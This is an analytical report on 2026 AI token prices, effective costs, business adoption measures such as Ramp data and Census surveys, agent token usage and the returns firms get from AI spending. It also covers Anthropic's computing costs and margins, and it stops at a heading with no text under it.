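Most of the difference comes from caching, the discounted reuse of text that a model has already processed. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) puts the saving at roughly 90% of the input price. If 94% of a firm's Opus tokens are cached input at 50 cents per million, 5% are fresh input at $5 and 1% are output at $25, a million tokens cost 97 cents. So effective prices can fall a lot while list prices stay the same.

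Another measure is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a science test. The research group Epoch AI finds that this cost falls about 13-fold a year, as newer and smaller models match what only the best ones could do before. A firm gets the full benefit only if the performance it needs stays the same. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) contrasts the rapidly falling price of a fixed level of capability with the cost of running frontier models. A firm that moves to each new flagship model pays the frontier price every time.

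Writers often mix these measures up. Kedrosky (2026) writes in *Chart of the Day* that token prices fall 13-fold a year. That matches Epoch AI's figure for prices at fixed performance, but none of the effective prices below fell that fast.

For a buyer, the cost of finishing a task is more useful than the price per token. A model at half the price costs 50% more per task if it needs three times as many tokens. Some newer models use more tokens because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer, while others use fewer because they reach the answer in fewer steps. SaaStr reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If Opus 5 had the same list prices as Opus 4.6, Opus 5.5's lower prices of $4 and $20 account for a 20% saving. The rest of the saving would require about 25% fewer tokens per task, or more caching.

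### Effective prices from 2024 to 2026

*The cost of AI is decreasing* (Ramp, 2025), which covers the longest period, found that the average price businesses paid fell by three quarters in a year. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp found a 41% fall between March and September 2026. Silicon Data, which publishes AI price indexes, also tracks an average price weighted by volume.

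| Series | Period | Price per million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | March 2024 to March 2025 | $10 to $2.50 | −75% |
| YipitData, cloud model services and OpenRouter | July to December 2025 | – | −39% |
| YipitData, cloud model services and OpenRouter | January to May 2026 | – | −6% |
| Ramp, OpenAI and Anthropic only | March to early September 2026 | $1.15 to $0.68 | −41% |
| Silicon Data | Late May to October 2026 | $2.07 to under $1 | −54% |
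| OpenRouter, paid use | Early January to late November 2026 | – | −84% |

Price levels aren't comparable across the series, because each covers different customers and models. The timing of price changes is more informative. Prices hardly moved in YipitData's series in early 2026, then fell steeply in the others from the summer on.

YipitData saw no meaningful change in the effective prices that large customers of services such as Bedrock paid between January and May, even as those customers shifted tokens towards high-end models. Something, probably caching, must have offset this shift by making each model's tokens cheaper. If CloudZero's customers saw similar price trends, the steep rise in AI's share of their bills that spring came mostly from using more tokens.

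The evidence for earlier periods is less consistent. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, finds that the average price buyers paid rose during 2025 even though prices in general fell, while YipitData finds that the average price paid fell 39% in the second half of that year. Prices for models of similar capability vary up to 100-fold, so a modest difference in which models a sample includes could reverse the trend.

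Reporters have also misread Silicon Data's index, which measures dollars per million tokens. Fortune (2026) cited it in June as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quoted an economist who saw this as proof that cheaper tokens lead firms to spend more. But if the index doubled, the average token had become twice as expensive, which is nearly the opposite of the economist's point.

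### Price cuts and what they cost Anthropic

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% at the end of July. Tunguz gives the new list prices as $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, compared with $5 and $30 for the flagship, Sol. Anthropic also announced price cuts in August. Roytburg reports that between August 1 and early September, businesses' effective price fell 38% to 48 cents for OpenAI and 22% to 90 cents for Anthropic.

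Some of that decline came from customers switching to cheaper models. But frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell by eight percentage points over roughly the same weeks, which would lower the average price by only about 7%. The rest must have come from price cuts, caching and cheaper choices within each group of models, which supports Kharazian's later view that price cuts mattered more than the move to lightweight models.

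By the autumn, changes to existing list prices mattered less, at least on OpenRouter. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day and found that 83% kept the same price all month. Cuts outnumbered rises by only 129 to 123. *OpenRouter price changes* (2026), also from overfeed.news, found that 97% of changes between late August and mid-November were to open-weight models. These counts give obscure models the same weight as popular ones and don't treat a cheaper new model as a price cut. But they suggest that OpenRouter's average price fell mainly because customers chose different models and cached more text.

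Without the roughly $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, and it would have grown 52% from the previous quarter instead of 47%. Growth in the second quarter was 144%, so the cuts explain little of the drop in the growth rate. They seem to matter more in dollar terms, because revenue rose by $1.44 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, and $600 million is about two fifths of that difference.

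Even this estimate may overstate the revenue Anthropic lost by cutting its prices. It appears to apply the old prices to the tokens customers bought after the cuts, but some customers would have bought fewer tokens, or gone to OpenAI, at those prices.

### Do lower prices pay for themselves?

The Jevons paradox is the tendency of total use of a resource to rise when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. A rise in use is not enough to increase AI labs' revenue, which grows only if the extra use more than offsets the lower price.

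Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price. Total spending rises as prices fall if elasticity is above 1, and stays flat if it is exactly 1. OpenRouter's figure was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). An elasticity of 1.2 is still high enough for spending to grow a little, though Kedrosky describes elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". At zero, lower prices would not increase use at all, and spending would fall as fast as prices.

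The 5.5 figure is probably a poor measure of how price affects usage. Token use also grows as new customers arrive and as agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a job) improve, and both would happen at constant prices. If tokens double for those reasons while prices fall 10%, this kind of calculation counts the whole doubling as an effect of the price drop. Once prices start falling quickly, measured elasticity drops even if customers haven't changed their behaviour.

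Spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold from early January to late November, as paid tokens grew 52-fold and their average price fell 84%. Dubach argues that token volumes and prices are moving at roughly the same speed, so cheaper tokens don't increase revenue by themselves. That became a fair description of OpenRouter only in October, when weekly spending stopped keeping pace with use.

OpenAI's discounts offer a better test because they have a clear start and end. OpenAI sold its Terra and Luna models on OpenRouter at large discounts from July 27 to August 14, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. However, most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs. A price cut can therefore benefit the lab that makes it and still leave the labs with less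 money overall, particularly if rivals have to match it.

### What a token count misses

A token count measures text processed, which is only loosely related to work done. Agents distort the count most because they send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. If an agent starts with a 10,000-token file and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, the model reads 390,000 tokens in total, although the file and the additions come to only 30,000.

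Requests from agents on OpenRouter averaged 86,200 tokens in October, about 24 times as many as requests from people. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. OpenRouter identifies agents by patterns in an account's requests, such as how quickly they follow one another, so a person may still be supervising. That possibility helps reconcile OpenRouter's figures with Ramp's finding that businesses' AI use follows the working week. Kharazian reports that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of weekly tokens in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025.

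Caching also makes it harder to separate changes in price from changes in quantity. Suppose a job uses a million fresh tokens at $5 per million, and a developer rebuilds it as an agent that also rereads a million cached tokens at 50 cents per million. The token count doubles, spending rises 10% to $5.50, and the average price per million tokens falls 45% to $2.75. No lab changed a price, and the firm may have got exactly the same result, but someone looking only at these figures might conclude that labs had cut prices sharply and the firm was using AI much more.

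The price of tokens used by agents on OpenRouter fell from $1.00 per million in early January, when it was higher than the price for people, to 12 cents in November. Phillips quotes OpenRouter co-founder Chris Clark attributing part of the market's price decline to cached text in long agent sessions.

Token counts can also rise without more useful work being done. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and labs usually charge for these as output. Longer reasoning uses more tokens for the same question, whether or not it improves the answer. Badly designed agents waste tokens by repeating failed steps or reading files they don't need, and some staff have used extra tokens just for show.

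Tokens from different labs aren't the same unit. Each lab has its own tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, so the same page may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another. Tokens don't measure computing either. EconoTimes points out that models need different amounts of hardware to process the same number of tokens, so a 25-fold rise in tokens, such as OpenRouter's over the past year, doesn't imply 25 times as many chips.

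### Why spending slowed in late 2026

Analysts have blamed the slowdown on holidays, saturation among heavy users, price cuts and tighter budgets. Token counts and prices would move differently under each explanation, though not always differently enough to tell the explanations apart.

In August and September, tokens on Ramp kept rising while spending stayed flat, which Kharazian had not seen before. This suggests that holidays were not the main cause, since they would have reduced token use and left prices unchanged. SaaStr also compares the summer with Christmas, when AI use dropped about 20% for two weeks, equal to roughly 3% of a quarter. The August dip would have had to be about two and a half times as large as the Christmas drop to explain Anthropic's whole shortfall. Holidays may still explain part of the August dip among Ramp's heaviest spenders.

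Saturation means heavy users have run out of work worth giving to AI, so their token use should level off even as prices fall. Spending per employee in Ramp's top 1% was 3% higher in October than in July. If those firms' effective price fell by a quarter, which is modest given the cuts since August, they were using over a third more tokens. That increase would be hard to reconcile with saturation, but the estimate is rough because their spending also includes subscriptions and rented chips, and Ramp doesn't publish tokens by tier. Kharazian's finding that growth slows as firms gain experience doesn't settle the question either, because he measures growth in dollars and falling prices could explain part of the slowing.

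Price cuts fit the figures best, since tokens rose and spending didn't, but the figures don't show whether a fixed budget kept spending flat. Suppose a company gives its engineers $1 million a month for AI and the price falls 20%. If they still spend the full amount, they get 25% more tokens. Without a limit, the company would buy the same amount if 25% was all the extra use it found worthwhile at the new price.

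Budgets can also cause prices to fall. Companies have set cheaper default models for their staff, which lowers the effective price directly and gives labs a reason to cut their prices. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, as saying that the time when customers wanted only frontier models "was not a durable era". His remark is somewhat more credible because it goes against his firm's interest.

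A few months of stable prices would help to separate the two explanations. If spending started growing again, price cuts had been holding it back, and if it stayed flat, budgets were the limit. Prices were fairly stable for cloud customers in early 2026 and spending grew quickly, so budgets weren't a tight constraint then, though bills were also much smaller. No similar test was available in the autumn. The nearest thing to evidence that budgets were the limit is OpenRouter's latest four-week comparison, in which tokens rose 39% and spending growth rounded to zero, which means the effective price fell about 28%. Fixed budgets would produce that result, but so could chance, and the comparison covers only one month on one platform.

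## Whether spending measures adoption

Businesses on Ramp's platform bought many more tokens in autumn 2026 than in the summer, for roughly the same money. Spending and use can also diverge for reasons unrelated to price. A firm may rely on free tools, or pay for subscriptions that nobody uses. How much these cases matter depends on what "adoption" means.

### Four meanings of adoption

In the loosest sense, an insurance company with 1,000 employees has adopted AI as soon as a manager puts a $20 chatbot subscription on a company card. In a fuller sense, it has adopted AI when 400 employees use a chatbot for work. It might go further and have a model draft every claims letter, so that the claims department would struggle without it. The AI may or may not improve the company's results, such as the cost of settling a claim.

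Payment records detect the $20 subscription well, but they are a poor guide to how many employees use AI, because a bill for 400 seats doesn't show who logs in. Using AI for the claims letters would probably appear as a monthly metered charge that rises and falls with the number of claims, though a large experiment can produce a similar bill for a while. AI spending doesn't show whether handling claims became cheaper. Measuring that requires the company's own accounts and some idea of what would have happened without AI.

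Ramp's adoption rate uses the loosest meaning of adoption, counting a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. JPMorganChase, which studies payments by small businesses, counts a business as an adopter permanently once it has paid for AI, and separately counts those paying in a given period as "users".

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses a stricter definition of adoption. It links Ramp's payments to employment records from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and counts a firm as an adopter only if it spends at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. By that rule, 26% of the 21,559 firms in the sample were adopters. The true rate would be higher, because the sample leaves out firms that started buying AI before Ramp had enough of their records. Even among these adopters, the lighter spenders, about 70% of the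 group, averaged only $2.78 per employee per month in their first three months. At that rate, the insurer could buy $20 subscriptions for 139 of its 1,000 employees.

### Ramp's 56.8% and the Census Bureau's 20%

Kharazian reports that 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI in October 2026. The US Census Bureau's figure was 19.8% in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

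The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and contacts each group every 12 weeks, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). About 20,000 firms answer in each two-week round. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks, and it weights the answers to represent all American employers outside farming. Each firm counts once, whatever its size, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

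Allen compares this with two other surveys from November 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which is answered by individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is answered by executives, firms employing 78% of the workforce used some form of AI.

| Source | Who supplies the data | What counts as adoption | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
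|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, October 2026 | Ramp's business customers | Any payment for AI that month | Firms | 56.8% |
| Census Bureau, early May 2026 | National sample of employers | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Firms | 19.8% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI used for work | Workers | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Executives | The firm uses AI | Workers, by employer | 78% |

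Weighting firms by employment can greatly change the measured adoption rate. Suppose nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 155 employees does. The adoption rate is 10% when each firm counts equally and 77.5% when firms are weighted by employment.

Weighting has a smaller effect in the real economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a longer set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey over the winter, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Employment weighting therefore leaves most of the gap with the Atlanta Fed's 78% unexplained. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census questions, offers a reason in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). When he gives more weight to larger firms in AI-heavy sectors, the Census answers also produce rates of 50% to 70%. The executive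 surveys, which cover around 1,000 firms or fewer, seem to include many such firms.

Ramp and the Census Bureau both count each firm once, so employment weighting can't explain the gap between their rates. Ramp's customers lean towards technology, but the gap persists within individual sectors. The table compares Ramp's March rates, from its *Business Spending Report* (2026), with the Census rates for early May.

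| Sector | Ramp | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 50.4% | 19.8% |
| Technology (Ramp) or information (Census) | 77% | 39.7% |
| Finance | 68% | 33.9% |
| Retail | 44% | About 14% |

Firm size doesn't explain the gap either. In September, half of Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees paid for AI. In August, the Census rate was about a fifth for the smallest employers and over a third for the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Free tools make the gap harder to explain, because the Census question covers them and Ramp's records don't. The gap probably exists both because Ramp's customers are keener on AI than other firms of the same size in the same sector and because the Census survey misses some of the AI that firms use.

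### Why the Census figure is probably too low

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), changing that wording raised the measured adoption rate from about 10% to 17% almost at once. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents first answered no but later in the same interview described using AI for hiring or accounting.

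The new question may still miss much of firms' AI use. European statisticians list eight AI technologies and ask firms whether they use any of them, which may help firms remember more uses than one general question does. The share of European firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the United States in early 2025, when 7% of firms reported using AI in production, and predicted an overall rate of 34%, twice the rate measured with the new question. The method is rough, and applying it to October's 10% gives 45%.

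Comparing the Census survey with the worker survey also suggests underreporting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms where at least some staff use AI account for 41% of employment. In the worker survey, 41% of workers said they used AI themselves. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses AI, which is hard to believe. The Census survey includes only businesses with employees, so the two surveys cover somewhat different populations, and workers may exaggerate their use. But many of the managers who answer for their firms probably don't know whether their staff use AI. Allen notes that 10% to 11% of respondents say they don't know whether the business uses it.

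Low response is another weakness. The National Academies put the response rate at around 10% for a round of extra AI questions, which still produced about 117,000 answers. Weighting can correct for too few replies from restaurants or very small firms, but not if managers who are too busy to respond use more or less AI than those who do respond.

Ramp's rate is still not a national one. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports, from Ramp's data, that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. Surveys of large companies don't give a national rate either. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations regularly used AI, but Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) notes that 36% of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

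Ramp and the Census Bureau agree much more closely on where AI is spreading than on the national level of adoption, so Ramp's index is a reasonable guide to direction but a poor one to the level. Both find the highest rates in the information sector, followed by finance, with retail well behind. Digital Watch reports that AI use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. Ramp's data also show slower growth at small businesses.

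### Wide but shallow use

Surveys also measure how much of a firm's work involves AI, for which payment records give only indirect evidence. According to TechInformed, among firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI, 57% used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose staff used AI for their own tasks, about 65% reported three or fewer kinds of task.

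Surveys of workers give a similar impression. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of individual job tasks. In the worker survey that Allen cites, 12% of respondents had used generative AI at work every day of the previous week, less than a third of those who had used it at all.

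Most of these surveys date from before or during the boom in early 2026, so use has probably deepened since. They still help explain why the median firm on Ramp spends about $16 per employee while the top 1% spend over $10,000. Using a chatbot now and then for emails costs little, while a firm whose software calls a model all day has made AI part of its operations and usually has a much larger bill.

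A company can spend heavily on AI without making it part of regular operations. Fortune (2026) describes a company that ran 14 or 15 AI pilots in the first eight months of the year and scaled up none of them, though all of them would count as AI spending. A consultant who advised the company blamed executives for starting from scratch each time instead of involving the legal and IT departments.

### Use that spending misses

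Ramp's records miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. The Census questions give a rough idea of how often staff use AI on their own. Staff used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms employees used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. Some of those employees may have had paid accounts. Free use can also be valuable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. These sources of payment data have no equivalent estimate for businesses.

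Bundling makes adoption of Google's AI especially hard to measure. Many firms get its Gemini models as part of Google Workspace, which includes email and documents, and their payments look the same whether or not anyone uses Gemini. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports that Google's measured adoption rate rose from between 1% and 2% to about 4% when Ramp improved its detection of payments for Google's API. The higher figure still excluded Gemini in Workspace.

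Firms that run open-weight models themselves are even harder to count. Ramp's closest measure is the share of all its businesses using platforms that pass requests to many models, which is 3.6%, but a firm running its own model does not need such a platform.

Falling prices cause spending to understate growth in use at firms that already pay for AI. Between the last full week of September and the week ending October 23, token volume in Ramp's records rose 37.1%, while spending rose 8.9%, less than a quarter as much.

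### Spending that exaggerates use

Idle subscriptions have the opposite effect. A firm that buys 400 seats pays the same whether 400 people use them or 40. Ramp's index doesn't measure how many seats go unused, and the available surveys offer only indirect evidence. When the Atlanta Fed asked executives about their own use of AI, for example, the most common answer was up to an hour a week. A lightly used subscription costs as much as one used all day.

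Spending can overstate adoption even when a firm pays only for the tokens it uses, because some staff have used tokens just to raise their usage figures. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers running agents solely to climb internal rankings of token use and avoid looking like Luddites. One health care company told him it kept a monthly spending leaderboard and wanted its engineers to spend more. A financial technology company rated developers on their use of AI in performance reviews. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal token ranking after employees gamed it.

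Gergely's spring 2026 account of 15 businesses suggests that firms had room to cut spending, though it doesn't estimate how much was waste. One software company with about 2,000 employees lowered its costs by 30% by changing the default model. The founder of another firm said that "stupid overspend" had lasted only a couple of months. If such waste was common, some of the boom in early 2026 was bound to be temporary, and the later slowdown partly reflects firms cutting waste.

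The most dramatic story of waste calls for some caution because it rests on one unnamed client. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) quotes a consultant who said a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. That would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The five largest customers averaged under $200 million a month over the first nine months of the year, though one of them could have had an extraordinary month.

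Start-ups that sell AI products to each other can also inflate the total. Suppose one start-up sells a support chatbot and another sells a tool for writing sales emails. Each pays the other $10,000 a month and pays Anthropic $7,000 for the Claude use behind its product. Payment records would show $34,000 of AI spending a month, although neither firm has any other customers. The use is real, but the spending lasts only as long as investors keep funding both companies.

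No source measures how much AI spending is of this kind, but the conditions for it exist. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) puts adoption among businesses with venture capital at 80% in March, compared with 50.4% overall. In the study by Kharazian and colleagues, 34% of adopters had venture backing, against 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Resellers can also grow large. Ramp reports that Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, went from $1 million to $2 billion in annual revenue in 26 months. But many of Cursor's customers are ordinary companies, so its size does not measure circular spending.

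### Sunday's share of tokens

A business can't get far up Ramp's spending tiers through chatbot subscriptions alone, but Kharazian (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Many investors assume that agents working around the clock account for much of the heaviest spending, which he tests by looking at weekends. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card payments.

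If agents ran evenly all week, Sunday's share would be one seventh, or 14.3%. The observed share depends on how many tokens come from such agents and on how much everyone else uses AI on Sundays:

Sunday's share = 14.3% × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the fraction of tokens from agents that run evenly all week, and *h* is Sunday's share of the remaining tokens. If nobody else used AI on Sundays, *h* would be zero and *a* would be 44%. If *h* were 3%, *a* would be 29%, and if it were 5%, *a* would be 14%. Kharazian's reading in effect assumes that *h* is about the same as for card payments, which puts *a* at roughly zero. But card payments include automatic subscription renewals and meals on weekend trips, so they may overstate how much office work people do on Sundays. Agents that run evenly all week therefore can't produce most of the tokens, but they could produce a substantial minority.

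Sunday's share of token use depends on when work arrives or when someone starts it, so it is much weaker evidence that people supervise the agents. A developer can start an agent on Tuesday morning and not look at it until the evening. A reader of Kharazian's letter also objected in the comments that customers' questions arrive mostly on weekdays, so a support agent that handled every one without human help would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday.

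A change in the mix of customers is a likely explanation for the fall in Sunday's share since 2025, and it doesn't involve supervision. Early heavy users included many start-ups, where people often work at weekends. As larger companies with ordinary office hours joined, Sunday's share would have fallen even if existing customers' agents ran as much as before. The absolute amount of Sunday use probably rose, since weekly tokens needed to grow by only 56% to make up for the smaller share.

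Hourly data would be a better test because they would show agents that a developer starts at five in the afternoon and leaves running overnight, when few people are watching. A record of who started each run and whether anyone checked the result, which the same commenter suggested, would be better still. For now, Kharazian's data are evidence against "software factories" that run without pause, but not against agents that work alone for hours at a time.

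### Heavy spenders' faster growth

Arguments that AI spending pays off often start from a comparison in Ramp's spring report. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025, the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue, growing over 25% a year. Revenue at firms with no AI spending grew 15% over the same period, or less than 5% a year.

The cause could easily run the other way, because a company whose sales are growing fast has more money for AI, more staff to buy it for and more work for it to do. A third factor, such as new funding, may also drive both. A start-up that raises $20 million will typically hire people, look for new customers and buy AI in the same year. For companies that sell AI products, the link is almost automatic, because each new customer uses tokens, which raises the company's AI bill.

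Ramp says the two groups grew at similar rates before ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that heavy spenders had always been faster-growing firms, but it doesn't rule out differences that arose later. A firm might have started growing faster in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, then bought AI in 2024. Kharazian and colleagues found signs of this in employment. In the year before adopting AI, the median adopter's headcount grew 6.0%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. For adopters that became heavy spenders, the median was 8.9%.

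For that reason, their study compares adopters with firms that adopted later. If one firm starts buying AI in January 2024 and a similar one waits until 2025, the difference in their 2024 hiring is an estimate of AI's effect. The method assumes that both firms would have grown at the same pace without AI, which is more plausible when both eventually buy it than when one never does.

Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy spenders rose about 10% relative to later adopters, but it didn't change detectably at lighter spenders. The effect at heavy spenders grew from about 7% after six months to 32% after 18 months, although fewer firms had been buying AI for that long.

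This is the best evidence so far linking individual firms' AI spending to their later outcomes, but it isn't proof. Heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the eleven months checked before adoption, when chance alone would usually produce one or none. A funding round could still explain both the AI purchases and the hiring. The firms were also small, with 27 employees on average, so a 10% rise means about three more people. Hiring is also a cost, and headcount doesn't show whether a firm took on staff because AI made each of them more productive or because its investors wanted growth.

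Census data show a less favorable link between AI use and jobs. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI more widely tend to perform better, but that employment was more likely to have fallen at firms that had built AI into their business functions and invested in changing their operations. These are correlations too. They also report that only 2% of AI-using firms had cut jobs because of AI. The Census data cover a far more representative group of firms than Ramp's, so the hiring at Ramp's heavy spenders may not carry over to the wider economy.

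Ramp's spring report also presents AI as a replacement for freelancers. Freelance marketplaces' share of business spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, and the heaviest users of freelancers supposedly saved 97% by switching to AI. That figure appears to come from a paper by Ramp's Ryan Stevens, in which each dollar cut from freelancer spending went with about three cents more spent on AI. The other 97 cents counts as a saving from switching to AI only if AI did all the freelancers' former work equally well. Some firms may have stopped needing the work or given it to employees.

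Experiments on single tasks have produced firmer results. Kharazian and colleagues cite one in which AI cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40%, and a study of a single company where customer service agents resolved 14% more issues with an AI assistant. Gains like these may not show up in a firm's accounts. An engineer at a financial technology company told Gergely that some developers spent $500 a day on Claude Code and produced code faster, but colleagues still had to review it, and reviews became the bottleneck. The company was paying for more code without shipping proportionately more software.

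### What firms say about their returns

Many firms can't tell whether their AI spending pays. In a survey by CloudZero (2026), 43% of companies tracked their AI and other cloud costs by customer and 22% by transaction. Without such figures, a company that adds an AI feature to its product can't easily work out whether the feature earns more than it costs. CloudZero sells software for tracking these costs, so it has an interest in the problem, but Gergely found a similar problem in his interviews. About half the businesses he spoke to had decided to let spending rise and were only then starting to measure the results.

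Where firms do measure, the results are mixed. Fortune cites a Bain survey of 951 companies in which nearly 40% of those that had measured their cost savings from AI saved less than 10%, after aiming for 11% to 20%. About 60% saved 10% or more, which is respectable, but companies that measure their savings may also manage AI better. In another 2026 survey, of senior executives in four countries, more than 90% of firms reported no material effect from AI on employment or productivity so far.

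Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the promised productivity gains from AI had not arrived by July (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*). In October, Moore reported an economist's warning that only technology companies were benefiting (2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*).

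Many firms can get no payoff from AI while a few gain a lot. The typical lighter spender in Kharazian and colleagues' study paid about $33 per employee a year at first. Even if AI returned ten times that, the benefit would be $330 per employee, too little to notice beside a salary of $100,000. Such a firm may report "zero financial payoff" only because it hasn't used enough AI for anyone to detect an effect.

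The heavy spenders' bills are large enough to need justifying. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use. One of its executives saw no clear link between token use and more useful features for customers, according to Axios. Continued spending doesn't show that the tools work, since 90% of the companies in Bain's survey were raising their AI budgets, including many that had missed their targets. An engineering director told Gergely that fear of falling behind was outweighing cost discipline. Purchases driven by that fear are weak evidence of value. Spending that continues after finance departments have reviewed the bills is better evidence, but most of Ramp's heavy spenders only reached that stage in the second half of 2026.

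## What labs owe for computing and what their sales must cover

A business can cut its AI budget within days, but the labs order most of their computing long before they need it. Anthropic typically signs contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Whether a lab can afford these commitments depends on how much of each sale it keeps and how fast its sales grow.

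### Where a lab's revenue goes

A frontier lab pays for computing to answer customers' requests, and this cost rises with use. It also pays for computing and staff to develop its next model, well before that model earns anything. When customers buy through a cloud provider, the lab pays the resale fee too.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's at about 65% in early 2026. Operating profit is what remains after the lab has also paid for development, resale fees, marketing and administration. A lab can have a high gross margin and still make an operating loss if it spends heavily on its next model.

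Published figures don't establish how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a gross margin of 85%. He also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure as $8.9 billion. Kahn's two figures add up to more than that, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay. If serving customers took only $2.4 billion, nearly three quarters of the computing spending went to development and other internal work. If the gross margin was 65%, as SemiAnalysis estimates, just over a third did.

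The totals are firmer. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
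|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 71 cents | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The charge alone is larger than the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. After paying for computing, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left, up from $6.0 billion in the second quarter.

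The rise in computing costs from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue is more worrying than the loss. The summer's price cuts account for only about 2 of those 10 cents, based on Anthropic's estimate of what the cuts cost. Most of the rest must come from the expensive short-term capacity or from computing that grew faster than sales.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor guide to its business. Most of the loss arose because notes that convert into shares became more valuable as the company did. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

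OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so no comparable filing shows its margins or what it owes each year.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

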